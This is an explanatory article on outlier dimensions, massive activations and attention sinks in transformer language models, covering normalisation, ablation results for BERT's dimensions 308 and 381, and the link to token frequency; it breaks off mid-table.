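# Outlier dimensions and massive activations in transformer hidden states

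## Hidden states, normalisation and what counts as an outlier

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token by a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state. Each position in the vector is a dimension, and researchers refer to a dimension by its index, such as 308. In most trained transformers, a few dimensions, called outlier dimensions, hold values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest.

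Setting a few outliers to zero can ruin a model. Outliers can also dominate the usual measures of how similar two hidden states are, and they make quantisation harder, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a coarse grid. Since 2021, researchers have described them in models from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers have used the word "outlier" for different things, from a learned parameter to a single number in one token's hidden state. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer processes a token.

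### One token's path through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model with 512-dimensional hidden states. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, and recent models have several thousand. An embedding table holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up this vector to use as the token's first hidden state.

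The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original model), applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that narrows it again. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for the variant used in Llama models. This variant computes two widened vectors, passes one through a smooth non-linear function, and multiplies the two together number by number before narrowing the result.

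Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state before block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block computes. The hidden state is the embedding plus the outputs of every block so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. If an early block adds 1,000 to one dimension, that dimension stays large even if later blocks add nothing to it.

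Leaving normalisation aside, Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single dimension would then be no more special than any other direction, and there would be no obvious reason for large values to collect in one or two dimensions. Normalisation, however, has parameters that act on one dimension at a time.

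At the end of the stack, an unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax (explained below) turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 and Llama predict each token from only the tokens before it. BERT is trained to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and where they sit

A sum of many outputs can grow or shrink, so transformers rescale hidden states along the way. The older method comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. LayerNorm takes the mean and the variance over the $d$ values of one hidden state:

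$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(h_j-\mu)^2$$

It then standardises each value and applies two learned numbers:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{h_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and the bias $\beta_j$ are learned parameters, usually initialised to 1 and 0. Each dimension has its own pair, which all tokens share. A large $\gamma_j$ magnifies the normalised value in dimension $j$, while a large $\beta_j$ shifts it by the same amount for every token. If both are zero, the output in dimension $j$ is zero for every input.

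Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and kept only the rescaling:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_j^2}$$

The factor $g_j$ scales dimension $j$ in RMSNorm, as $\gamma_j$ does in LayerNorm. The two methods standardise a hidden state identically when its mean is zero. Llama models use RMSNorm.

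RMSNorm scales every hidden state to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, before applying the learned factor, so an outlier in one dimension shrinks the values in all the others. For example, if one of 4,096 dimensions has a value of 1,000 and the rest have a value of 1, the root mean square is about 15.7. Dividing by this reduces the outlier to about 63.9, just under the maximum possible value of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, and the other values to about 0.064. The outlier then accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. Without it, the other values would have stayed at about 1.

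The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, which means they normalise after adding the block's output. GPT-2 and Llama are pre-norm, so they normalise only the copy that the block reads.

$$\text{post-norm: } h_{i+1}=\text{LayerNorm}(h_i+F_i(h_i))$$

$$\text{pre-norm: } h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i(\text{Norm}(h_i))$$

A pre-norm model has one more normalisation just before the output. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that post-norm networks start training with large gradients near the output, so a high learning rate makes them unstable, whereas the gradients of pre-norm networks are well behaved from the start.

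Where outliers can appear depends on where the model applies normalisation. In BERT, the hidden state that leaves a layer is the output of a LayerNorm, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ directly set the size of each dimension, and it makes sense to look for outliers among those parameters. In Llama, the stream passes from block to block without rescaling, and nothing in the architecture limits how large its values can grow. The learned factor of a pre-norm model is also less informative on its own, because it can be merged into the matrix that follows without changing the result, so the stream itself is the place to look for outliers.

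### Attention and attention sinks

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original model. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ and gets a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

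$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In GPT-2 and Llama, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

The formula divides each exponential by their total, so the weights for token $i$ always sum to one and depend only on the differences between scores. Ten scores of −5 produce the same weights as ten scores of +5, a tenth each. When nothing in the text is relevant, a head therefore cannot reduce its total attention by giving every token a low score. It can, however, give one token a higher score than the others. If one token scores 0 and ninety-nine others score −10, the first receives more than 99 per cent of the weight. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

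In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) used the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. They attributed this to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Weight that isn't needed elsewhere must still go to some token, and the first is the natural place because every later token can attend to it.

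The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information, which excludes words that draw attention because they matter. In BERT, the sinks are the structural markers at the start of the input and between its parts. In large language models, they are the first token, delimiters such as full stops, and words with little meaning of their own. The survey also gives a numerical test, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds the average by some large factor, for example 1,000. With that factor, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, because each token's attention weights sum to one and the average token therefore receives a total of one. Other researchers use the sink ratio, which measures how many attention heads put most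 of their attention on a sink.

### Ablation and perplexity

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model depends on a particular part. They fix that part at a chosen value, run the model, and see how much worse it performs. The part may be a pair of LayerNorm parameters, a whole dimension, or a single value at one token. As a control, they ablate the same number of ordinary parts chosen at random.

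Researchers usually replace the value with zero, which is a drastic change if the value is always near 1,000. Replacing it with its mean removes only its variation from text to text. If a model breaks when the value is set to zero but still works when it is set to its mean, the model relies on the value as a constant and does not use it to carry information about the text.

The most common yardstick for the damage is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each actual next token $x_t$ in a test text of $T$ tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

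$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Some papers report the loss instead, also called cross-entropy. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, and each additional unit of loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7. BERT's average covers only the masked tokens, which it predicts from context on both sides, so its figures are not comparable with those of GPT-2 or Llama.

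### Five definitions

The oldest of the five criteria is based on model parameters. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched the LayerNorm at the output of each BERT layer for dimensions whose scaling factor and bias were both far from the mean over all dimensions. This test requires no input text. They relaxed its thresholds for some models, using a third of the layers instead of half for BERT-large, and two standard deviations instead of three for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

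Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, started from cosine similarity, the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. It is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension $i$ has its own share in the similarity of two hidden states $u$ and $v$:

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The total of these shares, averaged over random pairs of tokens, measures anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Rogue dimensions are the few that contribute most of it. They were identified by ranking the dimensions, without a threshold. Averaging products gives more weight to dimensions whose values lie far from zero on one side. If a dimension swings between large positive and large negative values, its contributions largely cancel.

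Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to store large models in 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, they followed each dimension through all layers and called it an outlier feature if it was large in enough layers and for enough tokens. They set the cut-off for "large" at 6.0 because treating larger values separately stopped the loss of quality. They chose the thresholds for layers and tokens so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature.

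Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a smaller unit in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define an activation as a single number, at one token and in one dimension, and describe their definition of a massive activation as loose. A spike token is a token that carries massive activations.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied only the last layer, whose hidden state the model uses to make its prediction. They ran a model on 50,000 text fragments, pooled the absolute values of all dimensions, and marked the top 1 per cent as extreme. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median value is extreme. At least half of an outlier dimension's 50,000 values must therefore be extreme, so no more than 2 per cent of a model's dimensions can qualify.

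| Source | Term | What it measures | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Outlier dimension | A pair of parameters | LayerNorm scaling factor and bias both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Rogue dimension | A whole dimension, over pairs of tokens | Largest average contribution to cosine similarity; no fixed threshold |
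| Dettmers and colleagues | Outlier feature | A whole dimension, over tokens and layers | Magnitude of at least 6.0, in at least 25% of layers and 6% of tokens |
| Sun and colleagues (2024) | Massive activation | One value at one token | Magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state, or more |
| Macocco and colleagues | Last-layer outlier dimension | A whole dimension, over many inputs | Median value within the top 1% of absolute values in the last layer |

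A dimension can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose it holds 2,000 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and ordinary values everywhere else. It contains a massive activation, but it is large at only 0.02 per cent of tokens, far below the 6 per cent required for an outlier feature. A dimension that holds 8 at every token meets the 6 per cent requirement but contains no massive activation. The two thresholds also apply to different quantities. Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the residual stream, while Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, most of which have already been normalised in a pre-norm model.

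Fixed cut-offs have the further weakness of depending on the overall scale of a model's values. To address this, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses the ratio of the largest value to the median, and kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set. It takes the root mean square $s_j$ of each dimension over many inputs, then computes kurtosis as the mean of $s_j^4$ divided by the square of the mean of $s_j^2$. This gives 1 when all dimensions are equally large and approaches $d$, the number of dimensions, when one is far larger than the rest. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) applies a related formula to one hidden state at a time, subtracting the mean first, so that normally distributed values give about 3. Kurtosis allows comparison between models whose values differ in scale, but it does not identify which dimensions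 are responsible for a high result.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) uses a newer term, "residual sink", for a dimension whose values are large across tokens, by analogy with the attention sink, which is a token. Both appear as a dark vertical stripe in a plot, and the paper treats both as cases of what it calls outlier-driven rescaling, in which an outlier changes the scale of the other values.

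## BERT-base: removing dimensions 308 and 381

BERT-base has 12 layers, 768 dimensions and about 110 million parameters. When Kovaleva and colleagues set 48 of those parameters to zero, all in dimensions 308 and 381, the model lost much of its ability to fill in masked words. They had not expected this, because transformers usually withstand pruning, the deletion of weights to make a model smaller. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). They note that pruning can remove 30 to 40 per cent of such a model's weights without a significant drop in performance.

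### Finding the two dimensions

In the values Kovaleva and colleagues list, the scaling factor and bias of dimension 308 are both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in eight of the 12 layers. The same is true of dimension 381 in seven layers, so both dimensions meet the paper's criterion of six. Some values are much further from the average. In layer 11, the biases have an average of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and the bias of dimension 381 is 1.23.

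The LayerNorm scaling factors for these two dimensions are often unusually small. Dimension 381's factor is among the ten smallest of the 768 in every layer. Dimension 308's is among the smallest in the first six layers, the largest in layers 8 to 11, and the smallest in layer 12. A dimension with a small factor can still have a large value, because the number that enters the LayerNorm may be huge. In a small post-norm language model, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found massive activations in the sum just before the LayerNorm, but none in the hidden state after it. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found very small factors at the outlier dimensions of newer pre-norm models too, for example 0.006 where the average was 1.

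The index numbers themselves have no meaning. Kovaleva and colleagues found the outliers at different positions, and with opposite signs, in the copies of BERT-base distributed by Google and by the model library Hugging Face.

### What zeroing does inside the model

Kovaleva and colleagues set the scaling factor and bias of dimensions 308 and 381 to zero in the output LayerNorm of every layer. This changed 48 parameters (two for each dimension in each of 12 layers), or about 0.00004 per cent of the model's total.

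The intervention is larger than that percentage suggests, because it zeroes two of the 768 numbers in every token's hidden state at the end of every layer. The next attention block's weights for those two numbers then have no effect. The other numbers change too, because the next LayerNorm shrinks them less without the very large values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that outliers in newer models matter mainly because they rescale the other values in this way. Kovaleva and colleagues did not separate the two effects in BERT.

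Zeroing the same positions in the input embeddings or the linear layers made no significant difference in preliminary tests, so the paper concentrates on the output LayerNorm.

### Loss on masked words

Kovaleva and colleagues measured the loss on the validation part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 15 per cent of the tokens masked. The intact model had a loss of 2.30. Removing both dimensions increased the loss to 4.53, raising the perplexity on masked tokens from about 10 to about 93. As a control, they removed two randomly chosen ordinary dimensions and repeated this 1,000 times, which gave an average loss of 2.31.

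Removing only dimension 308 raised the loss by 1.03, to 3.33, and removing only 381 raised it by 0.14, to 2.44. Removing both raised it by 2.23, so keeping 381 avoids about half of that increase and keeping 308 avoids nearly all of it.

The same test on five other models of the BERT family gave results of the same kind:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Intact | Most harmful one removed | All removed | As many random ones removed |
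|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

RoBERTa is affected most. Removing one dimension raises its loss by a factor of 2.6, from 1.99 to 5.23. Removing both raises it almost fourfold, to 7.85, which increases perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Kovaleva and colleagues write that removing a single dimension causes the near-fourfold rise, but in their own figures it occurs only when both are removed.

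Kovaleva and colleagues also showed how RoBERTa filled in six masked words in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*. The intact model restored four of them and offered plausible alternatives for the other two. It did about as well without two random dimensions. Without the two outlier dimensions, it guessed nonsense for the masked words and also changed unmasked ones, turning the title into "lock". They warned that an attacker could quietly degrade a model by changing a few weights, and advised anyone who deploys one to check the file against a stored checksum.

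### Tasks after fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, rather than using it to fill in masked words. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, and then zeroed the dimensions. In a separate experiment, they zeroed the dimensions before fine-tuning. The table gives the intact model's score and the change in points.

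| Task | Intact | 308 removed after | 381 removed after | Both removed after | Both removed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
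| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| RTE (inference, small data set) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Removing the dimensions after fine-tuning lowered scores on every task, though by very different amounts. Sentence similarity depends mostly on dimension 308 and grammatical acceptability mostly on 381. On SST-2, removing either dimension alone had little effect, but removing both lowered the score by 20.8 points. Removing random pairs of ordinary dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points.

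These figures come from a single fine-tuning run per task, and BERT's results vary from run to run. Puccetti and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model five times. Removing the two dimensions lowered their average MNLI score from 84.5 to 58.4, a drop of 26.1 points, compared with 27.9 in the first study. CoLA fell from 56.9 to 15.9 and STS-B from 89.0 to 35.7, both larger drops than in the first study.

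Scores on the smaller tasks vary widely between runs. On MRPC, the average without both dimensions was 55.1, with a standard deviation of 16.3 across the five runs, so the drop in the original table was probably as small as 8.6 points by chance. The MNLI result is much more reliable, with a standard deviation of 3.3. RoBERTa-base did even worse than BERT-base. Its MNLI score fell from 87.6 to 59.4 without dimension 588, and to 44.9 without both 588 and 77. Guessing among MNLI's three possible answers would score about 33.

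Some dimensions with extreme parameters turned out to be harmless to remove, so Puccetti and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier only if it had extreme parameters and removing it did at least five times more damage on a task such as MNLI. Outliers are therefore important by definition. The informative findings are that so few dimensions qualify and that extreme parameters are a good guide to which ones do.

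### Removal before fine-tuning

The last column of the table shows how well the model recovers if it is fine-tuned without the dimensions. The drop in the STS-B score shrinks from 44.1 points to 1.6, and no task's score drops by more than 2.9 points.

BERT-base needs dimensions 308 and 381 as long as its other parameters stay fixed at their pre-trained values. Once those parameters can adjust, the model can learn to perform the tasks almost as well with the remaining 766 dimensions. The removal experiments therefore measure how much the rest of the network has come to depend on the two dimensions, not how much knowledge those dimensions hold.

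GLUE is a lenient test of recovery, however. Kovaleva and colleagues expected the model to recover, because even a BERT with no pre-training learns these tasks fairly well. They did not continue pre-training without the dimensions to see whether the loss on masked words would return to 2.30.

### Magnitude or position

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether removing any large LayerNorm parameters would be as damaging as removing dimensions 308 and 381. They ranked all the scaling factors in BERT-base's output LayerNorms by size, and ranked the biases separately. They then removed the top parameters in each ranking, regardless of their position in the model, along with the matching bias or scaling factor.

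| What they removed | Loss with 24 parameters removed | Loss with 48 parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Dimension 308 alone | 3.32 | |
| Dimension 381 alone | 2.44 | |
| Dimensions 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

Removing 48 parameters at the same two positions in every layer does clearly more harm than removing the 48 largest parameters. The results for 24 parameters are mixed, because removing dimension 381 alone does less harm than removing 24 parameters chosen by either ranking.

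The comparison also understates the role of position, because the two selections overlap. Dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers, and 308 has the largest scaling factor in layers 8 to 11. Removing the largest parameters therefore removes the same two dimensions in some layers. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that size and a consistent position both matter. That fits the architecture, since a dimension that is extreme in every layer gives later blocks a signal in a fixed place.

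Removing dimensions 308 and 381 in only the first layer or only the last layer had little or no effect. Removing them in layers 11 and 12 raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and the loss kept growing as the removal extended to earlier layers.

Removing the two values from the last layer's hidden state does little damage, even though the model makes its prediction directly from that state. This suggests that the damage arises when further blocks process a hidden state that lacks the values. Timkey and van Schijndel similarly found that zeroing the dimensions that dominate similarity scores in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions.

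Puccetti and colleagues removed each dimension from one layer at a time. Removing dimension 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, and removing dimension 308 did the most in layers 10 and 11. They suggest that this difference explains why 308 matters more for predicting masked words while 381 matters more for most tasks. Fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, so it may undo part of the model's dependence on 308.

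### Other architectures

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested four models outside the BERT family. ELECTRA's generator fills in masked words, XLNet predicts words in shuffled order, BART has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one, and GPT-2 predicts the next token. For these models, they disabled each dimension in turn and selected those whose removal did the most harm, without applying the threshold on parameter size.

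| Model | Task | Dimensions removed | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base generator | Masked words | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet-base | Words in shuffled order | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART-base (encoder only) | Summarising news | 2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | Next token | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Disabling one dimension in GPT-2 has little effect, but disabling six at once raised the perplexity more than 300-fold, adding about 5.7 to the loss. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the small effect of a single removal to GPT-2's size, since it has 770 million parameters and the other three models have at most 140 million.

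The intervention in GPT-2 was also different. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so its layers don't end in a LayerNorm. The intervention instead zeroed the weights and bias that each feed-forward block uses to write to the chosen dimension. The attention blocks and embeddings could still write to it, so, unlike in BERT, the dimension did not become zero. The small effect in GPT-2 may be due to this weaker intervention as much as to the model's size.

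Puccetti and colleagues also found two such dimensions, 187 and 759, in the Vision Transformer, which classifies images. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent on a test with 100 kinds of object, but only from 98.6 to 98.5 per cent on an easier test with ten kinds.

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They took the normalisation factors more than two standard deviations from the average and replaced them with the average. Perplexity rose from 7.83 to 61.95, compared with 8.04 when they replaced the same number of random factors. Replacing only the factors beyond six standard deviations raised it to just 8.35. Extreme normalisation factors therefore still matter in a recent pre-norm model, but the dependence is spread over more of them than in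 BERT. Replacing a factor with the average is also a milder change than setting it to zero.

### When the outliers appear in pre-training

Kovaleva and colleagues pre-trained a BERT-medium model, with eight layers and 512 dimensions, and saved a copy every 2,000 steps to watch outliers form. After about 50,000 steps, some of the scaling factors and biases began to drift from their initial values, and the training loss and perplexity started to fall at about the same time. By the end, the scaling factor and bias of one dimension, 417, were both more than three standard deviations from the average. The published BERT-medium has two such dimensions.

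Puccetti and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this experiment. The warm-up, the early phase of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value, ended at about the same step that the outliers appeared and the loss fell. Any of the three might therefore explain the others.

They then studied one of a set of BERT-base models that other researchers had trained from different random starting points for 2 million steps, saving checkpoints along the way. Its outlier dimensions were 218 and 674 in every checkpoint they examined. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then removed these two dimensions.

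Removing dimension 218, alone or together with 674, began to lower accuracy after about 80,000 steps, but removing only 674 did not at that stage. The damage grew until about 1 million steps, by which point the intact model had reached 83.5 per cent accuracy. The second million steps added only about one more point. During those steps, the damage stopped growing and varied a good deal between neighbouring copies, and accuracy without dimension 218 slowly rose again. The model's dependence on outliers therefore builds up over most of the period in which it is still improving. The experiment does not show whether outliers help the model to improve or only form alongside whatever causes the improvement.

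### The rival account: positional embeddings

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) also described outliers in BERT at about the same time, but argued that they start in the positional embeddings. These are learned vectors, one for each position in the text, that BERT adds to the token embeddings because attention by itself takes no account of word order.

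They looked at the hidden states rather than the parameters. Dimension 557 had the smallest value in 96.6 per cent of 3.68 million token vectors from BERT-base. In RoBERTa-base, they found the same pair of dimensions as the other researchers, 77 and 588. The BERT-base results probably differ because they used a different copy of the model, and outlier positions vary between copies.

Dimension 557 is also extreme in BERT's positional embeddings, but only for the first position. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8 per cent of the positional embeddings from the fourth position on. Luo and colleagues proposed that LayerNorm spreads these values to other tokens. In their account, LayerNorm's parameters adapt during training to preserve the large value at the first position. Because all tokens share these parameters, every token then acquires an outlier in that dimension, and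 the residual stream carries it to higher layers.

So LayerNorm also has a central role in their account. Three pieces of evidence are relevant to the remaining disagreement, which is about where the outliers come from.

**A classifier for position.** Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a token's position from its hidden state, and computed how much each dimension contributed to the answer. They defined the contribution of dimension $i$ as

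$$c(i) = |w_i \, v_i|$$

where $v_i$ is the value in the hidden state and $w_i$ is the classifier's weight. The outlier dimensions contributed most. This is weak evidence, because a very large value yields a large product even with a modest weight. Their classifier also had no constant term, and a dimension with nearly the same large value for every token could have supplied one. A high contribution therefore does not show that the value varies with position.

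Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected positions in the embedding weights, including the positional embeddings, and in the LayerNorm that follows them. The large values still appeared in later layers, so a trained model evidently does not need the embeddings to produce its outliers. The LayerNorm biases can also produce them. In layer 1, for example, LayerNorm adds a bias of −1.33 to dimension 308 for every token. The test does not show what made those biases grow during training.

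Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. Only the model with positional embeddings developed an outlier, in dimension 81. This is not strong evidence that they cause outliers, because the models did not learn equally well. The first reached a perplexity of 4.3, but the second, which had no information about word order, reached only 354.0. Outliers emerge at about the time when the loss begins to fall, so the second model might lack them simply because it barely learned.

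The problem affects any masked model. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a larger one without positional embeddings and got a perplexity of 147.18, against 4.06 with them. They also trained left-to-right models, which allow a fairer test. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was almost the same without positional embeddings (13.10) as with them (13.05). Haviv and colleagues suggest that a left-to-right model can infer each token's position from the number of earlier tokens it can attend to.

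*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared six ways of handling position in small left-to-right models, including none at all. Attention sinks formed on the first token in all six. The sink ratio was 20 per cent with no positional information and 18 per cent with Llama's method, which adds no positional vector to the hidden state. Attention sinks are tokens, not dimensions, so the comparison with BERT is indirect. But Llama models also have outlier dimensions, so positional embeddings are not necessary for outliers in general. They may still have determined where the outliers formed in BERT and RoBERTa.

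Luo and colleagues also reported a result that seems to contradict the large losses on GLUE. They zeroed the outliers in BERT's hidden states, averaged the states into one vector per sentence, and trained a linear classifier on these vectors. Accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues saw a drop of 20.8 points. But Luo and colleagues removed the outliers after the intact model had finished its computation, and their classifier learned from the altered vectors. Kovaleva and colleagues removed the dimensions inside every layer of a model that had already learned its task with them. As with removal in the last layer alone, the outliers matter while the model is computing its hidden states but hardly at all when a classifier uses the finished states.

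Puccetti and colleagues thought both mechanisms might be at work. They expected positional embeddings to matter most in the early layers, and they had found one outlier dimension whose removal hurts BERT in the middle layers and another whose removal hurts it near the end. However, the layer where removal hurts is poor evidence of where an outlier came from, since a value that forms early can become important late. Their own explanation for the outliers was instead how often each token occurs in the training data.

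## BERT-medium and Pythia-12B: the link to token frequency

In ordinary text, a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. Puccetti and colleagues argued that this skew, rather than the design of the transformer, causes outlier dimensions. They compared the values in BERT-base's two outlier dimensions with token frequency, then trained three BERT-medium models on text with altered frequencies. Macocco and colleagues later found a more direct link in the last layer of several newer models. The model they studied most closely was Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter next-token model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training.

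### Frequency and attention in BERT-base

Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on the WikiText validation set and recorded the values in dimensions 308 and 381 for every token at every layer. They estimated each token's frequency from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which resemble BERT's training data. The correlation between value and frequency peaked at about 0.5, much higher than for random dimensions. Frequency therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in the values.

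For dimension 381, the correlation with token frequency is near zero in the first and last layers and highest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most damage. For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades towards the end, but removing the dimension does the most damage in layers 10 and 11. If both dimensions mattered because they carry frequency information, removing 308 should do the most damage in the early layers, so only 381 fits that explanation. RoBERTa's two outlier dimensions differ in the same way. Leaving out the special tokens at the start and end of each text did not change the overall trend.

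The same values also correlate with how much attention a token receives. Plots of a BERT head's attention weights, with a column for each token that receives attention, often show vertical stripes at attention sinks, which are usually separators or punctuation marks. Puccetti and colleagues plotted all 12 heads of layer 10 for one example, and the stripes vanished when they zeroed dimensions 308 and 381. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with larger values in the two dimensions tended to receive more attention, except in some of the first and last layers, where the correlation was negative.

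Puccetti and colleagues suggest that removing the outliers harms BERT because its attention heads can no longer focus on the separators, but they leave this as a hypothesis. A token's frequency is also hard to separate from its function, since separators and punctuation marks are very common and also have a special structural role.

### Three BERT-medium models

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three BERT-medium models from the same initial parameters, for 327,500 steps each, and changing only the text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one separator per 256-token sequence, about a tenth as many. The third's had a separator after every sentence, but they replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. They counted a token as common if it made up more than one in 100,000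 tokens of the training text.

They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the index of the removed dimension in brackets.

| Training text | Intact | Worst outlier removed | Other outlier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (378) | 78.8 (281) |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 (378) | none found |
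| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 (362) | 75.8 (353) |

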